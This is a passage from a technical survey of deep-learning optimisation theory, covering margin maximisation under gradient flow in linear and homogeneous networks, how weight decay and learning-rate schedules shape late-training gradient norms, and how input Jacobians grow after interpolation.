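| 10⁶ | 0.0000011 | 14.8 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Limit | 0 | infinite | 0.949 | 0.949 |

Of the two points, (1, 0) is closer to the boundary throughout, so its distance is the normalised margin. Between t = 1 and t = 10⁶ this distance grows by 39%, while the output becomes 14 times as steep. Someone who logged only the input Jacobian would see the increase in steepness but miss that the boundary had moved away from the nearest example.

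The boundary also moves towards the other example, whose distance falls by more than half. The average of the two distances drops from 1.58 to 0.95. Margin maximisation raises the smallest distance, but a measurement averaged over the training set could show the opposite trend.

At the start, (0, 3) contributes three times as much to the gradient as (1, 0) because it is three times as long. Its gap then grows faster, so its share of the gradient shrinks, and the two contributions are equal at t = 1/3. Late in training, (1, 0) contributes three times as much as (0, 3), which matches the ratio of the components of ŵ. A third example at (2, 3) would not affect the limiting direction, because its gap would grow like 3 log t and its coefficient in the gradient would fall like 1/t³, compared with 1/t for the other two.

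The weights' angle to the first axis falls from 72° to 18°, and 85% of that change happens by t = 100. After that, the margin falls short of its limit by about 0.21/ln t, so halving the shortfall means squaring the training time, for example from t = 10⁶ to t = 10¹². Soudry and colleagues' general rates have the same form. For almost all data sets, the errors in direction and margin both shrink like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

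### The regularisation path

A penalty on the weights leads to the same direction. The regularisation path consists of the weights that minimise the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² for each λ > 0. Each minimiser is finite, but on separable data their norm grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and co-workers with proving that the minimisers' direction tends to the maximum-margin direction in this limit.

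At a fixed large norm R, the loss is roughly e^(−mR), where m is the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary. The direction with the largest m therefore has the lowest loss, by a factor that grows exponentially with R. In the two-point example, λ = 0.01 gives a norm of 3.8 and a margin of 0.89, and λ = 10⁻⁶ gives a norm of 12.2 and a margin of 0.93. When gradient flow reaches the same two norms, its margins are 0.88 and 0.93.

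*Regularization Matters* (2018) extends the result to homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy. As the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the weights that minimise the penalised loss tends to the largest value the network can attain. This is stronger than anything known for gradient descent on general networks, but it describes the global minimum of a non-convex problem, which training may not find. It also holds only in the limit, since at a fixed λ the minimiser generally does not maximise the margin.

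### Homogeneous networks

In a homogeneous network of degree L, the normalised margin is the smallest logit gap divided by the L-th power of the weight norm, so it depends only on the direction of the weights. Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow increases this margin overall, although it can fall for short periods.

The theorem applies once the loss, summed over the training set, drops below 1 for the exponential loss or log 2 for cross-entropy. This is stricter than zero training error. With 50,000 training examples, the average cross-entropy has to be under 0.000014.

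From then on, Lyu and Li track a smoothed margin. Let qₙ be the gap of example n, ρ the weight norm, and E the sum of e^(−qₙ) over all N examples. Then

smoothed margin = log(1/E) / ρ^L

The numerator lies between the smallest gap minus log N and the smallest gap. For 60,000 examples log N is 11, so the approximation is poor when the smallest gap is 12 and good when it is 1,000. In the two-point example, the smoothed and true margins are 0.49 and 0.67 at t = 1, and 0.926 and 0.933 at t = 10⁶.

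The proof that the smoothed margin never decreases is short. Write θ for the vector of all the weights. Split its velocity into an outward part of speed v, which only lengthens θ, and a sideways part of speed u, which changes its direction. Under gradient flow, E falls at the rate v² + u². Homogeneity implies that ∇qₙ·θ = Lqₙ, which ties the outward speed to the gaps:

ρv = L × (sum of qₙ e^(−qₙ)) ≥ L E log(1/E)

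The inequality holds because no gap is smaller than log(1/E). The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/E) − L log ρ, and its rate of change is

(v² + u²)/(E log(1/E)) − Lv/ρ ≥ L(v² + u²)/(ρv) − Lv/ρ = Lu²/(ρv)

The last expression is never negative. Growing the weights without changing their direction cannot lower the smoothed margin, and any motion perpendicular to the weight vector raises it, because that motion reduces the loss without increasing the norm.

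To describe where the direction ends up, Lyu and Li pose the network version of the SVM problem: minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ ≥ 1 for every example. Solving it is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin, since one can rescale the weights in any direction until the smallest gap is 1, and the direction with the largest normalised margin then needs the smallest norm. At a KKT point of this problem,

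θ = sum of αₙ ∇qₙ, with αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 wherever qₙ > 1

The weights are then a combination of the gap gradients of the examples with the smallest gap, just as ŵ is a combination of support vectors. In the two-point example, (1, 1/3) is (1, 0) plus one ninth of (0, 3).

Gradient flow approaches such points because the smoothed margin has an upper bound. This bound means there must be moments when the weights grow but their direction hardly changes. At those moments the negative gradient points almost along θ. The negative gradient is also a weighted sum of the ∇qₙ, with exponentially small coefficients on the examples with larger gaps. Lyu and Li conclude that every limit point of θ/ρ lies in the direction of a KKT point.

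That left open whether θ/ρ converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, showed that this cannot happen for networks built from the usual linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. These networks satisfy a condition called definability, which rules out functions that oscillate endlessly. Under gradient flow the path of θ/ρ then has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does each example's gap divided by ρ^L. The logits continue to grow, but the predicted label at any input eventually stops changing, except possibly where the limiting output is exactly zero.

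Ji and Telgarsky prove that if the network's weight gradients also vary smoothly enough, the updates in the limit point in the same direction as the weights. Prieto and colleagues measured something close to this in their modular-arithmetic networks, though they saw it soon after interpolation.

### Measured margins

Lyu and Li trained two four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, one with bias terms and one without, and calculated each network's normalised margin by dividing the smallest gap by the product of the layers' weight norms. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, both networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Their normalised margins kept rising but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

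With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, the networks fitted the data after about 20 epochs, and the margin rose much faster. These are the values for the network without biases:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
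| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

The margin increased 21-fold, but test accuracy did not improve. The margins are tiny because the product of the layer norms is a very crude measure of scale, so they are useful for comparing stages of one run but not as distances in input space. Lyu and Li also ran adversarial attacks on these networks to test whether the boundary had moved away from the data.

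The margin also increased in a VGG network on CIFAR-10, again with or without biases. Ji and Telgarsky plotted the normalised gaps of all the CIFAR training examples as two networks trained. One was a homogeneous version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The other was a standard DenseNet, which has biases and connections that skip layers. The curves levelled off for both networks, though no theorem at the time predicted this for the DenseNet.

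Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. Validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts that validation error can fall while validation loss rises, because the direction of the weights can improve while their norm grows. If the limiting classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as log t.

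However, the experiment is weak evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 9.1% between epochs 50 and 400, before the training error reached zero. Even at epoch 4,000, the training loss was about twice the threshold below which Lyu and Li's theorem applies.

### KKT points that are not optimal

For a linear classifier, a KKT point is always the global optimum, but for a network it may not even be a local optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two ReLU neurons and two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that at initialisation the first neuron has a positive output weight and is active on both inputs, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron then receives no gradient, so its weights never change, and the first has to fit both inputs alone.

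The neuron's incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), the only direction that treats the two inputs equally, but both inputs have only small components in that direction. The network therefore needs a squared weight norm of 8 to give both examples a margin of 1, whereas with one neuron for each input it would need only 3.88. Because the network is homogeneous of degree 2, dividing the margin by the squared norm gives normalised margins of 0.125 and 0.258 respectively, so gradient flow converges to less than half the achievable normalised margin. Moving the inputs closer to opposite directions makes the shortfall arbitrarily large.

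It is less clear how much this matters in practice. If the initial weights are Gaussian, such a start occurs about 0.6% of the time, given the angle between the inputs. It would be rarer in a wider network, because every additional neuron would also have to be inactive. But Vardi and colleagues also construct a four-neuron network in which every neuron keeps non-zero weights and the limit is still not a local optimum, so inactive neurons are not the only cause.

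They also show that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. A two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches at least a local optimum if, in the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example. That condition doesn't guarantee a local optimum for convolutional networks, which do share weights.

### A margin in weight space

In the linear case, the normalised margin equals the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary, because the weight norm is also the steepness of the output. This equality need not hold in a network. By the theorem, training tends towards weight directions that achieve a given logit gap with small weights, but small weights do not guarantee a distant boundary. Lyu and Li note that an example's normalised gap, divided by the Lipschitz constant of the network with its weights rescaled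 to norm 1, is a lower bound on the example's distance to the boundary. That constant can change as the weights rotate, so the normalised margin may grow without the boundary getting further away.

A tiny network shows the effect. Replace each weight of a linear classifier by a product of two weights, so that the output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Such diagonal networks can represent every linear classifier, but minimising the norm of the a's and b's amounts to minimising |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂|, which favours sparse solutions. Now train on the single example (1, 2):

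| Model and start | Limiting classifier, up to scale | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier, any start | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Diagonal network, at its best margin in weight space | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Diagonal network, started at a = b = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Vardi and colleagues use the starting weights in the last row in another counterexample. The second pair of weights begins at zero and receives no gradient, so the network never uses the more informative coordinate. All three classifiers label the example correctly and drive the loss to zero.

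The optimiser also determines which norm the margin is measured in. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margins in other norms, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule.

### Stopping after a finite time

In practice, training stops before the weights reach their limiting direction. In his survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) notes that getting within a distance δ of the maximum-margin direction generally takes a number of steps exponential in 1/δ, even for a linear classifier. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore treats a trained network as an approximate KKT point, meaning that it satisfies the KKT conditions up to small errors.

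A classifier can do well without exponentially long training, even though convergence is slow. Vardi cites Shamir's proof that a linear classifier achieves a large margin on most of its training examples long before it converges, which is enough to guarantee good performance on new data. The two-point example is also most of the way to its limit by t = 100.

A more serious problem is that the initial weights can affect the solution throughout any practical training run. Their influence on a linear classifier vanishes in the limit, because the weight norm grows without bound while their contribution stays bounded. Vardi describes a study of diagonal networks that stopped training at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the initial weights were large relative to that target, the network behaved like a plain linear classifier and showed no preference for sparse solutions. The asymptotic theorem describes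 only the sparse outcome, although both outcomes fit the training data.

### Biases, residual connections and normalisation

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, doubling every parameter doubles the output bias but quadruples the rest of the output. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also combine terms of different degrees. Smooth activations such as GELU are not exactly homogeneous of any degree.

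Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, whose departures from degree M grow more slowly than the M-th power of the weight norm. The degree-M part therefore dominates once the weights are large. They subtract a correction for the remaining terms from the numerator of the smoothed margin and prove that this corrected margin increases. The direction of the weights converges, and the norm grows at the same rate as in a homogeneous network of degree M. If the network is also differentiable in its weights and its gradient is nearly homogeneous, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the degree-M part alone. In the two-layer example, the output bias therefore drops out of the problem.

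The result covers fully connected networks with biases, VGG networks, and residual networks without batch normalisation. It requires a smaller training loss than Lyu and Li's theorem, small enough that the degree-M part alone classifies every example correctly. Cai and colleagues also prove a version for ordinary gradient descent, which allows any fixed learning rate provided the loss is first small enough for that rate. That version requires a twice-differentiable network, which excludes ReLU.

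Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, study ReLU networks trained on random batches instead. They keep exact homogeneity and prove that, with a constant learning rate, the direction of the weights approaches the set of KKT points. They assume that the normalised margin stays above some positive value from a certain step onwards. Gradient flow guarantees this once the loss is below the threshold, but with random batches it has to be assumed.

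*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) allows different parameters to scale at different rates. If separating the data requires the parameters with the highest rate, gradient flow minimises the norm of only those parameters. In a fully connected network with biases, the output bias can be the only parameter with the highest rate.

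Kunin and colleagues compare two classifiers on a linear problem with two balls of data, one for each class, centred at distance 1 from the origin on opposite sides. The first is a plain linear classifier, which finds the boundary farthest from the data. The second uses products of weights for some coordinates and a single weight for the others, and half the length of the centre vector lies in the product coordinates. It makes the single-weight part as small as it can, however close that brings the boundary to the data. For balls of radius 0.6, the first classifier's boundary is 0.40 from the data, while their formula puts the second's at 0.30. At radius 0.51 the distances are 0.49 and 0.15, and at radius 0.5 the second classifier's distance reaches zero.

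This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' result, in which the output bias drops out, because the two theorems make different assumptions. Kunin and colleagues assume that the data cannot be separated without the highest-rate parameters, whereas Cai and colleagues assume that the main part of the network separates the data without the lower-degree terms. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that when the highest-rate parameters are unnecessary, training discards them and continues to maximise a margin with the rest, and their simulations support this. *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019) had found a similar tendency in ensembles of homogeneous networks, where the margin problem discards the shallowest member as it tightens. A large network rarely needs its output bias to fit the training set, so the case in which the bias drops out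 is probably the usual one.

Normalisation layers, which remain the hardest case, fall outside Cai and colleagues' conditions, as does the softmax attention used in transformers. Kunin and colleagues include normalisation. Rescaling the weights before a normalisation layer does not change the output, so in a ResNet-18 the margin problem constrains only the norm of the last layer's weights and biases. The earlier layers can take any values that help separate the classes. Kunin and colleagues assume gradient flow, which keeps the norms of those earlier weights constant. They acknowledge that these norms grow under ordinary gradient descent, and that this could change the theorem.

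## How gradients with respect to the weights change

Training software commonly logs a "gradient norm", the norm of the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights. The same term sometimes refers to the norm of the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weights. In a homogeneous network trained without weight decay, the loss gradient shrinks towards zero after interpolation, while the output gradient grows unless the degree of homogeneity is 1. If the logged norm instead rises late in training, the best-supported explanation is an interaction between weight decay, normalisation layers and a falling learning rate.

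### Output gradients and loss gradients

In a homogeneous network of degree L, an example's logit gap satisfies q(cθ) = c^L q(θ) for every c > 0. Differentiating with respect to c gives ∇q(cθ)·θ on the left and L c^(L−1) q(θ) on the right. Setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

∇q·θ = Lq

The dot product of the weights and ∇q equals Lq and cannot exceed the product of their norms, so ‖∇q‖ is at least Lq/ρ, where ρ is the weight norm. By the log t law, q grows like log t and ρ like (log t)^(1/L), so the output gradient grows at least as fast as (log t)^(1−1/L). It grows no faster than that, because ∇q is homogeneous of degree L − 1. In a linear classifier the exponent is zero, since the gradient of w·x with respect to w is x. The exponent approaches one as L increases, so in a deep network the output gradient grows almost as fast as the logits.

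With the exponential loss, each example contributes −e^(−q)∇q to the loss gradient. Multiplying Lyu and Li's rate for the loss, 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), by the growth of the output gradient gives

‖∇loss‖ ∝ 1/(t (log t)^(1−1/L))

The product is only an upper bound on the gradient norm, because contributions from different examples could partly cancel. But the norm is at least as large as the gradient's outward part, which the margin proof shows is at least L E log(1/E)/ρ, where E is the total loss. This lower bound falls at the same rate as the product.

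The smallest two-layer network shows both trends. Let the output be ab, with a = b at the start and a single example whose logit gap is ab. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the two gradients change as follows:

| Logit gap | Time since the gap was 1 | Norm of the output gradient | Norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 19 | 3.2 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 1,245 | 4.5 | 0.00020 |
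| 15 | 117,000 | 5.5 | 0.0000017 |

The output gradient nearly quadruples while the loss gradient falls by a factor of about 310,000. The loss gradient on random batches shrinks in much the same way, because each example's contribution becomes tiny. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, describes the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where batch gradients shrink during training and often end up near zero.

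### Weight decay and larger gradients

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* that weight decay can leave large gradient norms at the end of training. They compared runs with and without weight decay on small-image data sets. Weight decay raised the gradient norms of a ResNet-18 under SGD, Adam and AdamW, and of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation.

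In a network without normalisation, weight decay applied as a penalty on the loss directly explains part of the effect. Training can come to rest only where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, at ∇loss = −λθ, so the full-batch loss gradient has norm λρ instead of zero. This is too small to account for the measurements, since Xie and colleagues found that the penalty's contribution was several orders of magnitude smaller than the gradient norms they recorded. A more likely reason is that weight decay limits the size of the logits, so each example keeps a noticeable gradient. These gradients nearly cancel over the whole training set but not within a batch.

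Their theory explains less. One theorem gives an upper bound on the gradient norm that increases with λ, but the bound can increase without the norm increasing. Another covers weight decay that is not multiplied by the learning rate η. This is equivalent to a penalty of strength λ/η, so every change in η moves the point at which training would settle. Defazio objects that neither result explains why the norm should rise over time.

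Xie and colleagues also proposed a version of Adam that weakens weight decay when recent gradients are large. Compared with AdamW, it cut the ResNet-18's test error on CIFAR-10 from 5.08% to 4.91% and a ResNet-34's on CIFAR-100 from 22.99% to 21.76%. They take this as support for keeping gradient norms small, but adjusting the decay also changes how much the weights shrink, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

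### The equilibrium in a scale-invariant layer

Defazio's explanation concerns layers followed directly by normalisation. Rescaling such a layer's weights w leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is homogeneous of degree 0 in w. Euler's identity with L = 0 then says that the layer's gradient g is orthogonal to its weights:

g·w = 0

The gradient also scales inversely with the weights. Halving w doubles g, because the same change to w then turns it through twice the angle. This rescaling doesn't change the network's function, so a larger weight gradient from this source is not evidence that the input Jacobian or the decision boundary has changed.

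Because g is orthogonal to w, a plain gradient step always lengthens the weights, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either leg. Weight decay shortens them. For SGD with learning rate η and decay λ,

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = (1 − ηλ)² ‖wₜ‖² + η² ‖gₜ‖²

The norm stops changing when the two effects balance. Since ηλ is tiny, its square can be dropped, which leaves 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²‖g‖², or

‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

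Defazio credits Van Laarhoven with this steady-state analysis. If the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is too low, weight decay outweighs the gradient steps, so the weights shrink and the gradient grows. If the ratio is too high, the reverse happens. Every normalised layer therefore approaches the same ratio, whatever its size or starting weights.

Momentum changes the learning rate in this formula. A gradient enters the running sum at full size and then shrinks by a factor β at each step, so it contributes 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times its own value in total. The effective learning rate, allowing for momentum, is η/(1 − β). These are the equilibrium ratios for λ = 0.0001:

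| Learning rate η | Momentum β | Effective learning rate | Gradient-to-weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The ratios in the momentum rows hold when the decay term also passes through the running sum, as it does in PyTorch's *SGD*. If decay were applied outside the sum, the ratio would be (1 − β)√(2λ/η), or 0.0045 in the second row.

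Lowering the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the ratio ‖g‖/‖w‖ tenfold, but the logged gradient norm ‖g‖ may rise by less. It equals G/‖w‖, where G is the gradient norm the layer would have if its weight norm were 1. If G stays constant, the equilibrium gradient norm is proportional to (λ/η)^(1/4) and the weight norm to (η/λ)^(1/4), where λ is the weight decay. The gradient norm then rises by a factor of 3.2 and the weight norm falls by the same factor.

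The layers also take time to reach the new equilibrium. For small deviations without momentum, the equation for the norm gives a response time of about 1/(4ηλ) steps. With λ = 0.0001, this is 25,000 steps at η = 0.1 and 2.5 million at η = 0.001. Lowering η quickly at the end of training therefore raises the equilibrium ratio but makes the layers slower to reach it.

### Defazio's runs and his correction

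Defazio tested the formula on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Under SGD without momentum and with the constant settings in the first row of the table, the normalised layers' ratios started at different values but soon settled at the predicted one. He then added momentum of 0.9 and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero after a short warm-up. The measured ratios followed the changing prediction for most of the run. Near the end, both the predicted and the measured ratios rose steeply, and the measured ones lagged behind.

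The language model had 120 million parameters and the Llama 3 architecture, and was trained on 200 billion tokens of educational web text with a weight decay of 0.05 and a cosine schedule. With AdamW, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training, while the weight norm fell. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the rise.

For AdamW, Defazio derives the same ratio with both norms reweighted by Adam's scaling of each coordinate, assuming there is no momentum and the scaling changes slowly. The derivation fails for the original Adam with a squared-norm penalty because Adam then rescales the decay as well.

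His correction makes the decay coefficient follow the learning rate:

λₜ = λ ηₜ/η_max

The learning rate then cancels in the equilibrium formula, and the ratio becomes the constant √(2λ/η_max). If η were just removed from the decay term, the ratio would be √(2λ)/η, and a tenfold cut in the learning rate would raise it tenfold, compared with about threefold with the original decay term.

AdamC, the corrected AdamW, removed most of the late rise in the language model's gradient norm, kept the weight norm steadier and reached a lower loss. On ResNet-50, the correction eliminated the steep rise at the end, but a slow, roughly linear increase over the whole run remained. Defazio doesn't explain this slow increase and leaves open whether removing it would require a stronger intervention, such as projecting the weights back to a fixed norm.

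The language-model result does not show what happens after interpolation, because language models do not reach zero training error. They usually see most of their training text only once, and the next word is often uncertain even given all the preceding ones. Noise therefore keeps their gradients large even near a minimum. Defazio contrasts this with the gradients that shrink when a model trains many times on a small data set. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) also treats weight decay in the two settings separately.

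The equilibrium formula does not depend on the training error, so it also applies to networks that interpolate. G falls as the network fits its data better, and if weight decay has enough time to act, ‖w‖ and ‖g‖ both fall in proportion to √G. A 10,000-fold drop in G would reduce each of them only 100-fold. Weight decay can therefore make the gradient much larger than it would be without decay, even though the logged gradient norm still falls.

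### Evidence from other optimisers and schedules

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 under a cosine learning-rate schedule. More decay gave higher gradient norms with every optimiser, and at 0.5 the norms rose sharply near the end of training. The norms stayed fairly flat under a schedule that held the learning rate constant until the last fifth of training. Both findings fit the equilibrium formula, in which a falling learning rate produces a late rise in the norms.

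The gradient norm rises by very different amounts in different runs. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that after warm-up, with a linearly falling learning rate, the norm changed by only 25% under AdamW and hardly at all under AdamC, but that it more than doubled under Schedule-Free training with a weight decay of 0.05. Schedule-Free methods average the weights instead of following a schedule that lowers the learning rate, so the formula for a falling η does not directly explain that increase. A weight decay of 0.002 gave a flatter gradient norm but let the weights grow undesirably large.

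Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, doubts that orthogonality matters much in transformers, where most linear layers do not feed directly into normalisation. Chou altered AdamW so that the part of each update perpendicular to the weights no longer affected their norm, then trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Accuracy was 77.15%, versus 77.45% with ordinary AdamW, and the weight and gradient norms barely changed.

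Momentum is a simple explanation for this null result. Successive updates overlap, so each update partly repeats movements already contained in the weights and increases their norm. For updates of fixed size with β = 0.9, Chou's formula gives a growth in the squared norm of 19 times the squared length of a single step. The perpendicular part of the current step contributes only about 1/19 of this growth. Removing that part should lower the equilibrium norm by about 3%, which is too little to determine whether the underlying gradients are orthogonal to the weights.

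Chou derives the correction from the weaker assumption that updates have a steady size and eventually become independent of the weights. The squared weight norm then settles at a value proportional to η/λ, so λ again has to change in proportion to η to keep the norm constant. In vision transformers, AdamC did steady the weight and gradient norms, but this was evidently not enough to improve accuracy, which was 79.70% after 300 epochs, compared with 79.73% for AdamW.

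*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) applied the same correction to Muon, an optimiser that sets the nonzero singular values of each momentum matrix to roughly 1 before using it as the update. Defazio's argument does not apply to Muon, because the size of a Muon step does not depend on the gradient norm. Apte confirmed that gradients are orthogonal to the weights in layers directly before normalisation, but found that the momentum was not orthogonal to them and that Muon's updates pushed the weights outward.

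In a language model with 932 million parameters, constant weight decay reduced the typical weight size by about 60% from its peak, while corrected weight decay kept it nearly flat. The corrected run matched the other's best validation loss in 29% fewer steps. Muon discards the gradient's size, so a smaller gradient norm cannot itself explain this benefit. The more plausible cause is the size of the weights relative to the updates.

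### Loss spikes when the weights become too small

Weight decay can also shrink normalised weights so far that training becomes unstable. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, trace this instability to the curvature of the loss. In a scale-invariant layer, the gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖, and the curvature, which is the gradient's derivative, is proportional to 1/‖w‖². Halving the weights therefore quadruples the curvature without changing the network's function.

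Gradient descent is stable in a given direction only if the learning rate times the curvature is at most 2. With a larger product, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error. Let κ be the layer's largest curvature when its weights have norm 1. The condition ηκ/‖w‖² ≤ 2 then sets a minimum safe norm:

‖w‖ ≥ √(ηκ/2)

For η = 0.01 and κ = 200, the minimum norm is 1. At a norm of 0.5, the learning rate times the curvature would be 8, four times the limit of 2. Li and colleagues also define a boundary for loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). It uses the curvature along the gradient instead of the largest curvature, because a step raises the loss only if it overshoots in the direction it takes.

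In fully connected networks trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.003 and weight decay from 0 to 0.03, strong decay caused spikes when the networks had batch or layer normalisation, but not in matching networks without it. If κ and G stayed the same, raising the weight decay λ from 0.001 to 0.03 would shrink the equilibrium weight norm by a factor of 2.3 and raise the curvature 5.5-fold. Spikes also became more pronounced with stronger decay in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer with 187 million parameters. However, the transformer runs used decay coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 1, whereas 0.1 is more usual.

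Li and colleagues tracked individual layers and found that sustained falls below the spike boundary coincided with jumps in the loss. They filtered out brief crossings because earlier work had found that these need not cause a visible spike. The boundary is therefore better for locating an unstable layer than for predicting each jump. The equilibrium equation also suggests that such a layer can recover, because a spike produces a large gradient, and a large step orthogonal to the weights increases their norm again.

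Fitting the training set does not by itself make spikes more likely. At equilibrium, ‖w‖² falls in proportion to G, so the curvature κ/‖w‖² increases only if κ falls more slowly than G. In Li and colleagues' three-layer network, trained on synthetic data, the curvature of the normalised layers increased and came to dominate the whole network's curvature.

Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, so the derivation applies to them only loosely. Li and colleagues therefore tested the effect of switching off weight decay for the feed-forward blocks in the 187-million-parameter model. These blocks had been identified as the main source of high curvature in a smaller transformer. Spikes became less frequent, and the training loss was consistently lower.

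## How gradients with respect to the inputs grow

After a homogeneous network trained without weight decay interpolates the training data, the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs eventually vanishes on the training set, but the input Jacobian grows slowly for as long as the logits do. Weight gradients follow a similar pattern. Most published measurements of the Jacobian cover all of training, however, so much of the growth they show probably comes from initially fitting the data.

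### Why the logits have to get steeper

Take two training examples x and x′ with different labels y and y′, and suppose that the network classifies both with a logit gap of at least q. The difference h = z_y − z_y′ is then at least q at x and at most −q at x′. It has to fall by 2q on the way from one to the other, so somewhere on the straight line between them

‖∇h‖ ≥ 2q / ‖x − x′‖

If two examples of different classes are at distance 2 and each has a gap of 10, the slope somewhere between them must be at least 10. If q grows like log t, as it does under cross-entropy in a homogeneous network, the steepest slope must grow at least as fast. The slope must be larger where examples of different classes are closer together, which may be why Khromov and Singh found steeper networks on larger training sets. As they increased the training set from 100 to 4,000 examples, their lower bound on the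 Lipschitz constant grew about fourfold, roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.37.

Homogeneity also limits how fast the Jacobian can grow in the long run. If ρ is the weight norm and L the degree,

J(x) at weights θ = ρ^L × J(x) at weights θ/ρ

The factor ρ^L is the output scale, which grows like log t. The Jacobian at θ/ρ depends only on the direction of the weights, and Ji and Telgarsky proved that this direction converges. The Jacobian at a typical input therefore grows like log t late in training. Faster growth is a sign that the logits are not yet growing logarithmically, or that the weights are still changing direction.

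Squared error also sets a lower bound on the slope, but further training does not raise it. The targets for two examples x and x′ of different classes are √2 apart, so a network that fits both has a slope of at least √2/‖x − x′‖ somewhere between them.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant from both sides

Khromov and Singh's lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm at any training example. For an upper bound, they multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU and max-pooling never increase the distance between two inputs, so each contributes a factor of 1. A residual block x + g(x) contributes at most one plus the constant of g.

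The product of the norms can be far too large, because one layer may shrink the inputs that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. Such errors multiply with depth. In a ResNet-50, the upper bound was already around 10²⁷ at initialisation, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

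Transformers have no upper bound of this kind. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that the sensitivity of standard self-attention grows with the size of its input, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

The lower bound seems much closer to the true value, at least near the data. For small fully connected networks, Khromov and Singh recomputed the largest Jacobian norm on about a million points, including test examples and mixtures of pairs of examples, and it stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they mixed the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. These checks cannot rule out steep regions far from any image, but such regions matter less for how a classifier behaves on realistic inputs.

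### Growth over the whole of training

Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short one-dimensional signals in ten classes. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold from initialisation, and the upper bound, the product of layer norms, grew 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold but the upper bound only 10-fold. So the upper bound can understate how much the Lipschitz constant grows.

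For one run at width 256, they also give the lower bound at several epochs, along with a cruder estimate, the steepest slope between any two training examples:

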